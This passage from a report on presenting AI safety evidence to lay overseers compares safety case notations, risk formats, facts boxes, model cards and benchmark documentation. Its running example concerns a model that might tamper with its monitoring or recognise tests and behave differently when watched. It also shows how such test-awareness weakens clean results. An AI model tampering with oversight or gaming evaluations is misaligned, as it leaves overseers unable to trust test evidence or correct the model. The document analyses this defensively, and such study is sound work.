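Supporters of GSN mainly compare it with ordinary prose, which is still a typical format for safety cases in industry, according to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024). Not all engineers write clearly, and a long document with many cross-references is hard to follow. According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), the most important problem is that the people who write, review and approve a safety case may each understand the argument differently. *How Do Practitioners Perceive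 Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that practitioners also like that GSN has few symbols.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group argues that better understanding leads to better questions. Its example is a control system with two protection systems, one built to a stricter safety level than the other. The diagram shows this choice, so a reader can ask why the developer considers those levels right for the hazards. The answer might provide a justification that the safety case lacked.

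A diagram could plausibly help an overseer this way, but only if the reader knows enough to wonder about the safety levels and the diagram includes them. The working group warns that putting an argument into GSN doesn't make it true.

### The case for words and tables

Holloway, a researcher at NASA, says he finds GSN confusing. His paper presents one short safety argument as a GSN diagram and in five written formats: ordinary prose, structured prose, an outline, a table laid out like a geometry proof, and a notation based on the programming language LISP. He notes that lawyers and philosophers make complicated arguments almost entirely in prose, and that the clearest safety case he had seen in earlier work was also in prose. He expected safety engineers to settle eventually on some form of text, with diagrams only as a supplement.

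Holloway's case depends partly on the idea that some people prefer words and others prefer pictures. The experiments on diagrams are a reason for caution, because participants' preferences often didn't match how well they performed.

Nine years later, Heavner and Holloway worked out two formats in more detail. The first, which they call a monograph, resembles a short paper in four parts:

1. The main conclusion, with any assumptions that apply to the whole argument.
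2. A list of the supporting claims, from the most general to the most specific.
3. The argument for each claim, starting with the most specific, so that readers see the support for a claim before they have to rely on it.
4. A glossary.

The tabular format has the same four parts, except that the third is a table like the one above for the monitoring claim. Heavner and Holloway recommend the monograph for people who know little about the system, because research on reading suggests that such readers benefit from a fully explicit text. Experts might do better with the table, which leaves some steps for them to work out. This matches the expertise reversal effect, and it would make the monograph the better choice for most overseers.

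They also advise writers to state each assumption only once, at the highest level where it applies, because repetition could make readers more confident than the evidence justifies. With the monitoring claim, however, an overseer who reads the assumption about tests on the first page may have forgotten it by the time they reach the 300 results.

In their own example, the conclusion is that the developer has "eliminated or sufficiently mitigated" all identified hazards, but the list of supporting claims shortens this to "eliminated". A reader who looked only at the list would get a stronger claim than the argument supports. The same thing can happen in a GSN diagram, where authors have to fit claims into small boxes.

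### Which of these claims researchers have tested

The claim that GSN improves understanding comes mainly from the experience of companies that use it. The closest experiment that Labunets and colleagues summarise is a pilot by de la Vara and colleagues, who gave 15 students safety requirements as text or as labelled diagrams and found no difference. The diagrams were not GSN, and 15 students are too few to rule out a substantial benefit.

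Holloway did not evaluate his five formats. He thought a proper comparison would be very difficult, and that this probably explained why nobody seemed to have done one. An experimenter would have to decide, for instance, whether it is worse for an argument to leave people unconvinced of a true claim or to convince them of a false one. But an experiment that reports the two kinds of mistake separately can leave that decision to overseers.

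Heavner and Holloway based their advice on studies of how people learn from texts. They ran no experiment with safety cases and did not say which of their two formats is better. Tables did well in the security experiments, but that doesn't show that a table is the better format for a safety case, because those tables listed attacks, whereas Heavner and Holloway's table contains the steps of an argument.

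### How notation might affect the writer

A format can also influence the person who writes the safety case. Someone trying to show that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest, a tendency called confirmation bias. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) tested experimentally whether the notation affects the structure of the arguments people write.

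Hobbs's later paper, *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), cites this experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, but does not give the size of the effect. He explains the bias by saying that writers using GSN start with the claim that the system is safe and then look for support. Writers using prose can start the same way, so the instruction to defend a claim may matter more than the use of a diagram.

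Hobbs's experience at BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for products whose failure can be dangerous, supports this interpretation. The company wrote six safety cases for one operating system between 2010 and 2016, using GSN alongside a statistical method, and auditors accepted them all. For the 2018 version it kept GSN but asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe and then try to answer each objection. The engineers found more than 20 problems that the earlier safety cases had missed.

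One problem concerned an automatic check that programmers were supposed to run on their code. They told the company they followed the procedure, but when it asked whether they could think of any exceptions, some recalled that colleagues did not always publish new results after revising their code. They had worried about this for some time but had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

Hobbs distinguishes three kinds of doubt, which also apply to the monitoring claim:

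- The claim is false. The model has tampered with its monitoring in real use.
- The evidence is faulty. In some of the 300 tests, the model had no means of reaching the monitor.
- The evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim. The model never tampered, but it knew that it was in a test.

The company's experience was not a controlled experiment. Its engineers were re-examining a familiar product, and Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found the problems he describes. Still, changing the question while keeping the notation seems to have made the difference. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) similarly argues that safety cases need a better process instead of new notations. An overseer could ask a developer for a list of the objections it considered, whatever the safety case's format.

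### The missing experiment

Researchers do not appear to have tested non-experts on the same safety case in different notations, with flaws planted in some copies, to see who finds them. Recent work has instead focused on automated methods, including *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which uses language models to review GSN diagrams, and *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026).

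In 2014, Hoisl and colleagues compared three ways of describing software tests: ordinary language, a diagram and highly structured text. The task included finding errors. People who used ordinary language were faster and more accurate, but they were checking software models rather than safety arguments.

Researchers could write sound and flawed versions of the monitoring claim and several similar AI safety claims. Lay readers would receive them as ordinary prose, structured prose, an outline, a table or a GSN diagram. Every format would contain the same statements and come with a short lesson on how to read it.

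## Experiments on presenting probabilities and test results

The monitoring claim rests on the same result, no tampering in 300 tests, whether a developer presents it as a paragraph, a table or a GSN diagram. An overseer has to know how much that result rules out, which isn't obvious from the number alone.

### What 300 clean tests rule out

Suppose the model tampers with its monitoring in a share *p* of the situations where it could. The chance that it never does so in 300 tests is:

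(1 − *p*)^300

A model that tampers 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance of producing 300 clean tests, and the chance is lower if it tampers more often. A clean record would therefore be surprising if the model tampered more than 1% of the time. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The rule of three gives nearly the same bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean tests. Here, that is 3/300, or 1%.

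A rate of 1% sounds low, but it would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses that gave the model the same opportunity. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. A model that tampered once in every 1,000 opportunities would have about a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests, and would tamper about 1,000 times in a million such uses. The developer would need about three million tests without tampering to lower the upper bound to one in a million.

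The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the developer wrote ten scenarios with 30 small variations of each, and the model reacts the same way to every variation of a scenario. The developer then has ten independent results instead of 300, and the upper bound rises to 26%.

Most importantly, the rule assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of the tests and never tampers in those, but behaves normally in the rest. Only the rest provide any information, so the upper bound becomes roughly:

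3 / (300 × (1 − *r*))

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on the failure rate in real use | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10,000 |
| Half | 2% | 20,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 100,000 |
| All | 100% | 1,000,000 |

The developer can't tell from the 300 clean results which row of the table applies, so it needs separate evidence about how often the model recognises tests.

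### How many alarms are real

Psychologists have mostly studied a different problem that overseers will also face, which is how to interpret an alarm when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's runs are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 5% of the harmless ones. An overseer then has to judge how likely a flagged run is to be harmful.

Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer:

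(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

The same problem is easier to solve when it is stated in counts. Of 1,000 runs, 10 are harmful, and the monitor flags 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 harmless runs. Of these 59 or so alarms, 9 are real, or roughly 15%.

Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. The counts must all come from the same group of cases. If a developer instead writes that the monitor flags 90 out of 100 harmful runs and 5 out of 100 harmless ones, the counts no longer reflect how rare harmful runs are, and the reader has to do the harder calculation again.

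The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how rare harmful runs are. If only 10 runs in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor would flag 9 of them along with about 500 harmless ones, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. An overseer who knows only that a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs can't tell what share of its alarms are real. The developer may not know how rare harmful runs are either, and presenting a guess as a natural frequency can make it look like an observation.

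### Accuracy with percentages and natural frequencies

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems of this kind, such as how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. None of the students knew Bayes' theorem. They solved each problem in two versions, a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if it was exact, allowing for rounding, and the student's written working showed a valid method.

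With the full information, students solved 16% of the problems when the numbers were given as percentages and 46% when they were given as natural frequencies. A shorter version of the problems included part of the calculation. In the monitoring example, it would state that 59 of 1,000 runs were flagged and that 9 of the 1,000 were both flagged and harmful. Students still solved only half of the shorter problems in natural frequencies.

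The most common mistake was to calculate how often both things happen, which in the monitoring example would give 0.9%. The next most common was to give the test's detection rate as the answer. An overseer who did this would think 90% of the monitor's alarms were real.

*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 results from 30 papers and confirmed that natural frequencies help. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports the average accuracy rates from that meta-analysis. The table adds results from two other studies. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* tested medical students, and *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* also tested tree diagrams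 that split a group of cases into branches.

| Experiment | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Salzburg students, full information | 16% | 46% |
| Salzburg students, shorter version | 28% | 50% |
| Medical students, average of four tasks | 7% | 45% |
| Tree study, text only | 6% | 42% |
| Tree study, tree only | 22% | 60% |
| Meta-analysis, no visual aid | 4% | 24% |
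| Meta-analysis, with a visual aid | 26% | 47% |

People did better with natural frequencies in every row, but in the meta-analysis most still got the answer wrong. People were also faster with the tree of natural frequencies, taking a median of just under three minutes, compared with more than four and a half minutes with either kind of text.

Many people fail Bayesian reasoning problems even when the information is given as natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants converted the counts back into probabilities and so lost the benefit of the simpler format. They suspect that school is partly responsible, because German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities and may not regard counts as proper mathematics. Overseers who are used to percentages in budgets and forecasts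 might also convert counts back.

Fenwick and colleagues describe research in which people who were more skilled with numbers did better with both formats. In an experiment by Johnson and Tubau, people with weak number skills succeeded only when both the wording and the numbers were as clear as possible.

### Training people or printing the answer

Short courses can greatly improve how well people interpret test results. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant when given probabilities. After they learned to translate the probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% could.

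The benefit of learning natural frequencies can also last. In a study that Fenwick and colleagues describe, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught some people to use Bayes' theorem and others to draw grids or trees of natural frequencies. Accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 60% with the formula and 75–90% with the drawings. Five weeks later, the formula group had fallen to around 20%, while the drawing group still did well. But when the researchers offered rewards, people taught the formula kept their accuracy at about 70%, and some of them had deliberately practised. In another study, two months after a one-hour class, 47% of medical students taught natural frequencies solved the problem, compared with 16% of those taught the formula.

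A board or legislative committee could realistically take an hour's class, unlike the 12-week course in argument mapping at Princeton. But these experiments asked people to calculate a number that a developer could have given them. Kunzelmann and colleagues came closer to testing this alternative by giving advanced medical students diagrams that already contained the answer, so the students only had to identify the right number. The students were correct 70–73% of the time with probabilities and 80% with natural frequencies, a much smaller gap than in most experiments. Their medical knowledge probably helped, so lay readers might do worse. If a developer writes "9 of the 59 alarms were real", the overseer doesn't have to calculate the number or find it in a diagram.

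Probabilities can work better than natural frequencies for some questions. Stegmüller and colleagues asked people how often two things occur together, such as having breast cancer and testing positive. People did better with probabilities in three of the five layouts, because the probabilities gave the answer directly, whereas the natural frequencies had to be combined. A similar question for a monitor is what share of all runs are both harmful and undetected. In the example, this share is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, and the developer could print that figure too.

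Solving these problems is closer to discrimination than remembering a text is, because someone who can solve them will reject the false claim that 90% of alarms are real. But the experimenters always supplied the correct figures, so participants never had to ask whether the 1% was measured properly or whether the monitor would perform as well against a model trying to evade it.

### Drug facts boxes

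Attempts to summarise technical evidence for lay people go back further in medicine than in AI. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spend up to a year on a new drug and publish documents that are typically hundreds of pages long. In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) call these documents practically inaccessible and propose a one-page summary. The main part of the summary is a table showing how many people experienced each benefit and harm with and without the drug.

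Schwartz and Woloshin found that only 13% of drug advertisements in popular magazines gave any data on benefits, and those that did often exaggerated the benefits. One advertisement for Lipitor, for example, promised to cut the risk of stroke by nearly half. The absolute risk over four years fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, or by 1.3 percentage points. OpenAI's figure of 57% fewer flags for GPT-6 Astra is also a relative reduction, so readers need the number of flags per 1,000 runs to judge how much it matters.

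In 2009, Schwartz and Woloshin published two randomised trials of the box, one about heartburn drugs with 231 people and one about heart drugs with 219. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, reports that everyone received printed advertisements for two drugs, with either the usual small print or facts boxes, and posted back their answers. According to Dartmouth Medicine, 72% of people with the boxes correctily identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without. Of those without the boxes, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. Woloshin told the radio station WNIN (2014) that 68% of people with a box chose the objectively better drug, compared with about 30% of those with standard information.

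Choosing the better of two drugs tests discrimination, which makes this one of the most relevant results for overseers. But the ordinary small print did not contain the same information as the boxes, so people may have done better because they had the figures at all, rather than because the figures were in a table.

Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 people in the UK information about antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older adults. Some people read the information in a table and others read the same information in prose. They answered 12 questions with the material in view, such as how many out of 100 children on antibiotics had a ruptured eardrum (the answer was one). About six weeks later, they answered similar questions from memory.

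The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations, so the average table reader scored higher than about 65% of prose readers. Its advantage on the later memory test was only 0.12 standard deviations. People with weak numeracy or little education benefited as much as others. But the table made no difference to which treatment people recommended, how informed they felt or how much they trusted the information. Brick and colleagues deliberately chose treatments with no clear best option, so the results couldn't show whether the table improved decisions.

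These results are more modest and more trustworthy than the earlier ones. Brick and colleagues counted 11 earlier experiments on facts boxes. All favoured the boxes, but nine used convenience samples and none had specified its statistical tests in advance. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a German guideline on health information, which had stricter criteria, included only two small trials, both favourable, and made no clear recommendation.

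More explanation doesn't always help people understand. *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension* (Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2022) tested handouts for an invented drug on 1,119 adults with arthritis and related conditions. Those whose handout had extra text about warnings and side effects understood the side effects less well. An AI developer who wants readers to notice one important caveat may therefore do better to leave out minor ones.

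### GRADE tables and icon arrays

A facts box lists results but may not show how far to trust them. Researchers who review medical evidence often rate its certainty with a system called GRADE. Each row of a GRADE summary-of-findings table covers one outcome and gives the risk with and without treatment, the number of participants, and the certainty of the evidence, rated high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the rating for reasons such as biased studies, too little data, or indirectness, meaning the evidence comes from people or conditions different from those in question.

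Test results are only indirect evidence of how a model behaves in use if the model can recognise tests. A table row for the monitoring claim could give the result as 0 in 300 tests, the upper bound as 1 in 100 uses, and the certainty as "low, because the model may recognise tests". This would put the caveat next to the result it weakens. But whoever filled in the table would have to judge the certainty, and a developer might rate it "moderate".

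In 2010, Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman tested summary-of-findings tables on 33 people at a meeting of the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes medical reviews. Each person received a review with or without a table and answered two questions about the results. Of those with the table, 93% answered the first question correctly and 87% the second, compared with 44% and 11% of those without it. People with the table found the main results in about 90 seconds, while those without it took four minutes. The sample was small and familiar with such reviews, and the people without a table had to search a long document. The experiment supports putting the main results in one place, but it doesn't show that GRADE's layout is better than a short paragraph. The two questions also didn't test whether people noticed when a certainty rating was wrong.

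Another medical format, the icon array, is a grid of small symbols, one for each case. An array for the monitor would have 1,000 dots, with the 10 harmful runs in red and a circle around each of the 59 runs that set off an alarm. Readers could see that most circled dots aren't red.

The evidence for icon arrays is mixed. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which arrays of natural frequencies helped most fourth-grade children find the exact answer to problems like the one about alarms. But Brick and colleagues cite a study in which adding icon arrays to facts boxes did not improve comprehension, and another in which people understood a table and a flow diagram better than an icon array, a bar chart or a risk scale. Making the icons more realistic doesn't seem to help. In two studies by Sirota and colleagues, pictures helped only when they showed which cases belonged to which group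 and the text had not made this clear.

A facts box already makes simple comparisons easy, so an icon array adds little. The array may be more useful for the monitor, where readers have to see how two groups overlap.

### What readers understand by "unlikely"

The monitoring claim describes tampering as "unlikely" but gives no probability. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have used reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to study how people interpret such words. The IPCC defines "unlikely" as a probability of at most 33%, "very unlikely" as at most 10%, and "very likely" as at least 90%.

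In 2009, Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked people what probabilities they thought the IPCC meant by phrases such as "very likely" in sentences from its reports. Readers tended to give figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the definitions. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended, and "very unlikely" a higher one.

A larger 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Some participants could consult a table of definitions, while others saw the numerical range next to each word. Those who saw the range interpreted the words closer to the way the IPCC intended and distinguished better between them. A system card therefore communicates probabilities better with a number in the sentence itself than with a glossary at the back.

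Numbers also matter because the acceptable probability of failure depends on how often people use the system. On the IPCC's scale, a failure rate of 1% would count as "extremely unlikely", the term for anything up to 5%. In a million uses, that rate would still mean 10,000 failures.

Budescu's experiments measured whether readers understood what the authors meant, but didn't test whether the authors were right. A developer who replaced "unlikely" with "less than 1 in a million" would be clearer, but 300 tests couldn't support the claim. An overseer who knows the rule of three could at least see from the number that the developer needs about three million tests or some other kind of evidence.

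### A confidence number for the whole argument

Some engineers want to calculate how much confidence a whole safety case deserves, which is different from the failure rate it claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this confidence to confidence in a weather forecast. If it is sunny on 19 of every 20 days when a forecaster predicts sun, we can have 95% confidence in the forecast. Similarly, a developer might claim that a model fails in less than 1% of uses and have 60% confidence in the argument for that claim.

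*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines 12 ways of calculating a number for confidence in an assurance argument. Most need someone to rate each piece of evidence, then combine the ratings with a formula. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the inventors' own examples to see whether the results still made sense. For nine of the 12 techniques, at least one change produced a result that didn't. Of the other three, two came without an example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this kind of test.

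One technique gave a safety argument covering 21 hazards a score of 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence about one hazard from good to very bad, and the score fell only to 0.765. When they instead added a record of real-world operation that counted strongly against safety, the score fell to 0.777. In both cases the argument would still have counted as acceptable under the technique. An overseer who looked only at the score could miss an uncontrolled hazard because the evidence about the other 20 was good.

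The same technique was far too sensitive to how people counted the hazards. Graydon and Holloway took the version with one badly supported hazard and counted 19 of the others as one. The score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079, even though the system and what people knew about it hadn't changed. A developer could raise a score just by dividing well-controlled hazards into smaller ones.

Another technique gave about 89% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced that 85% to 0.1%, the result was still 86%, which is far too high for an analyst who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete.

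The inventors had little evidence that their techniques were accurate. In one survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would lead to more accurate assessments, but they had only seen a presentation about it. Graydon and Holloway accept that the underlying theories of probability may be sound, but object that nobody had shown that using them in this way gives trustworthy answers. They also worry that people could trust a precise number more than a verbal judgement based on equally little evidence.

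Barrett and colleagues know of these problems but still think the numbers are useful. They use Assurance 2.0, which requires reviewers to check the logic of an argument before they calculate anything. They argue that the calculation can help developers find the most important doubts and decide when they have done enough work. They also argue that its arithmetic is simple enough for non-technical decision-makers to check.

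Their example is a claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. The argument has seven parts, with invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. If the parts are independent and all necessary, confidence in the claim is the product of these probabilities, about 0.17. A more cautious method adds up the doubts (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5) and subtracts the total from 1. The result is negative, so they round it up to 0.

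Reaching 95% confidence with either method would require a probability of about 99.3% for each of the seven parts. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the seven parts are only a small piece of a full safety case. The methods also penalise thoroughness, because every extra step that is at all uncertain lowers the total. Assurance 2.0 lets people adjust the result by hand to compensate, which makes it more subjective.

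Comparing the total confidence in two versions of an argument may be more useful than relying on either total alone. In the example, resolving a doubt about how quickly the developer would detect an attack raises confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving a doubt about the shutdown procedure raises it only to 0.20. This comparison could help a developer decide which doubt to investigate first, even if both totals are wrong, provided the errors affect both similarly.

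Barrett and colleagues also suggest having several language models estimate the probabilities, which would make the estimates easier to reproduce. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always gave "medium" confidence would be perfectly repeatable but uninformative.

Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives a diagram that rates the evidence, the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence separately. The diagram is better than a single number because an overseer could see that confidence is low even though the evidence looks strong, and ask why. Their general preference for visuals over text is harder to justify, since people in the security experiments found facts more accurately in tables than in diagrams.

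They also advise developers to state the chance that something will go wrong instead of the chance that it won't, because people take more risks when they read the positive version. A developer would then write that a model "may fail in up to 1% of uses" instead of "works safely in at least 99%". This could make overseers more cautious about badly supported claims, but also about well-supported ones.

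## Trials of short cards and summaries about AI systems

An overseer usually has to judge a whole AI system, not a single number or argument. Several groups have therefore tried to summarise the main facts about a system in about a page, as facts boxes do for drugs. The best-known attempt is the model card, a short document about a model's uses, performance, biases and limitations. Google proposed a set of fields for the card in 2018, according to Google's *Model Cards*.

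Engineers mostly write model cards for other engineers. Huang, Brooks and Mace (2024), in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, propose a plainer version for policy readers. It would have too little detail for an AI researcher, but enough for a policy reader to ask follow-up questions. They warn that plain wording can't make up for missing safety details. In their example, a model card said too little about where the training data came from for readers to notice a risk in the data.

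### The Impact Assessment Card

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested a short card against a fuller report. The card describes one use of an AI system in phrases of at most 11 words. The top gives the system's purpose, the people it affects and its risk level under the EU's AI Act. Below that, a table places each risk next to the measures meant to reduce it, and another section lists the data and the models' accuracy. The card ends with contact details for complaints and any safety certificates.

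The trial involved 235 people in the United States: 65 software developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the population by age, sex and race. They judged two fictional supermarket systems. One recognises customers' faces at the checkout so they can pay without a payment card, and the other reads number plates in the car park. Each person received the card for one system and the report for the other. The report covered the same topics at greater length.

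After reading each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system, whichever they chose. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee. Members of the public wrote to the people running the system, either to thank them or to ask them to remove it.

Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document its writer had used. They agreed 85% of the time and settled their disagreements in meetings with their colleagues. To score 3, an email had to explain what the system was for, make a clear recommendation, and mention at least two risks and two ways to reduce them. Higher scores required more risks, more ways to reduce them, and a better argument. The times in the table cover both reading and writing.

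| Group | Quality with report | Quality with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. The gains in quality were large, at roughly 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations. Members of the public scored higher with the card than compliance experts did with the report. The public gained the least of the three groups but was the most likely to prefer the card to the report, at 70% compared with 58% of each expert group.

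### What the emails measured

The researchers had not planted flaws in either system's documents, so neither recommending nor rejecting a system was wrong. The task therefore measured how well people argued for a decision, but not whether they could tell a good system from a flawed one. Emails that recommended a system and emails that rejected one both scored about 3.0 on average.

The scoring may also have favoured the card. People scored higher for mentioning several risks and remedies, which the card lists side by side and makes easy to copy. None of the five scoring criteria covered whether the evidence was sound. The scorers belonged to the team that had designed the card. They were not told which document each writer had used, but they may sometimes have recognised the card's phrases in an email.

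Some participants questioned what they read. The writer of one top-scoring email objected that the latest security patches were not enough to protect customers' facial data from theft, and argued that the committee should judge the system by what happens when it fails. Overseers need to raise such objections, but Bogucka and colleagues did not count how often participants did so with each document.

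The researchers could have tested whether readers notice bad remedies by giving some of them a card with a remedy that doesn't address its risk. For example, the card could promise to delete number plates after 30 days as protection against staff misusing them on the first day.

The trial also required much less reading than a system card does. Every group took less than ten minutes on average to read the report and write the email, so either the report was short or people skimmed it. A summary of a 212-page document has to leave out far more.

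### Short and long model cards

Bogucka and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which Vanessa Bracamonte and her colleagues showed non-experts short and long versions of a model card. People rated the long versions as harder to understand and interpret, but the short versions made them trust the AI slightly less.

Both results are ratings, so they don't show that readers of the short card understood more. The lower trust could be healthy caution from readers who noticed they had been told little, or general scepticism. If people trust a system more because its card is longer, a developer could gain trust just by adding pages.

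### Narrative or questions and answers

In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) gave 39 people the same information about an automated hiring system's training data in one of two formats. Some read it as a narrative, while others chose questions and saw the answers. When both groups then criticised the system, the format affected which problems they emphasised, how accurate their criticisms were, and how useful they found the information.

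*Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), a web page about the experiment, describes the differences without giving figures. People who read the narrative connected several problems and drew conclusions that went beyond the text. The question-and-answer group made more specific criticisms and felt more in control, but they looked up only the problems they already suspected and missed others.

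The question-and-answer group may therefore have seen fewer of the facts, so the results may reflect how much people read as well as how the information was arranged. The experiment also involved only one hiring system, so it can't show whether either format would make people criticise a well-chosen dataset just as much. Still, the researchers checked whether the criticisms were accurate, which brings the experiment closer to an overseer's task than ratings of trust or clarity would.

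An overseer assessing the monitoring claim would probably ask how many tests the developer ran and how often the model tampered. Someone who has never heard of models recognising tests would not ask whether this one did, and would learn only that 300 tests found no tampering. Overseers who question a chatbot about a system card instead of reading it run the same risk.

### Tracing a score to its source

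Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, address the narrower problem that readers often can't tell what a published test score refers to. Despite its name, Evaluation Cards is a website that collects scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) from leaderboards and other public sources, and shows what information is missing.

Suppose someone reads that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a test of mathematical problems. The website traces this score through five levels:

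| Level | What it identifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection published under one name, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | The particular test | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Readers can then see whether two scores with the same label measure the same thing. With the same approach, they would see that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute ran different tests on GPT-6 Astra.

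The website adds four warning signals:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the record includes the settings that someone would need to repeat the test. The basic ones are the maximum length of the model's output and the "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also need a plan and limits.
- **Completeness:** how many of 28 fields contain information, including what the benchmark is for and its known limitations.
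- **Provenance:** whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries.
- **Comparability:** whether scores for the same model differ by more than 5% between organisations or test settings.

Researchers and policy readers see the same records in different forms. The research view lists each missing setting by name. The summary view, the default, instead shows the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also describes in plain language what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The website gives no grades or pass marks.

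### The audit of public test results

In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues applied these signals to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

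The website counts a setting as missing when it isn't in the underlying database, so some of these gaps may come from how the results were collected. This problem affects the completeness scores even more. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its fields filled in (three of 28), but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card in the database that supplies most of the descriptions. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for completeness and the others 11%. The median is therefore low largely because most benchmarks lack a card, and their creators may have documented them better elsewhere.

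For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so an overseer could rarely check a score against a second source. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same metric, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5%. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations. One organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, and another reported 61.8%.

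Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks. The lower figure is limited evidence that others check developers' safety claims, because developers run many safety tests privately. The 300 tests in the monitoring claim, for example, might never appear in a public collection of benchmark scores.

Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation. A developer could record the purpose, settings and scoring rule of all 300 monitoring tests even if its model recognised every one as a test. The website also doesn't judge whether a score is good enough for a particular use, which overseers often have to decide.

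### What the 12 interviews can show

Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people between February and April 2026 about how they used test results and what they thought of the website. The policy interviewees wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. One participant said the website was better than the other ways of reviewing results, and another thought the time it saved was "huge".

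The interviews are useful evidence about what information people look for and can't find. They are weaker evidence about lay overseers, because only two of the 12 interviewees worked purely in policy (an assistant to a European politician and the head of policy at a non-profit). Three others combined policy with running or leading evaluations, and the rest had technical jobs. The researchers also recruited interviewees through their own contacts, so critics may have been missing.

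Nobody in the interviews had to tell reliable scores from unreliable ones. The researchers plan to test systematically how well the website works for its users. The summary view is a plausible design for policy readers, but there is no evidence yet that it improves their decisions.

### Whether summaries free attention or hide the weak step

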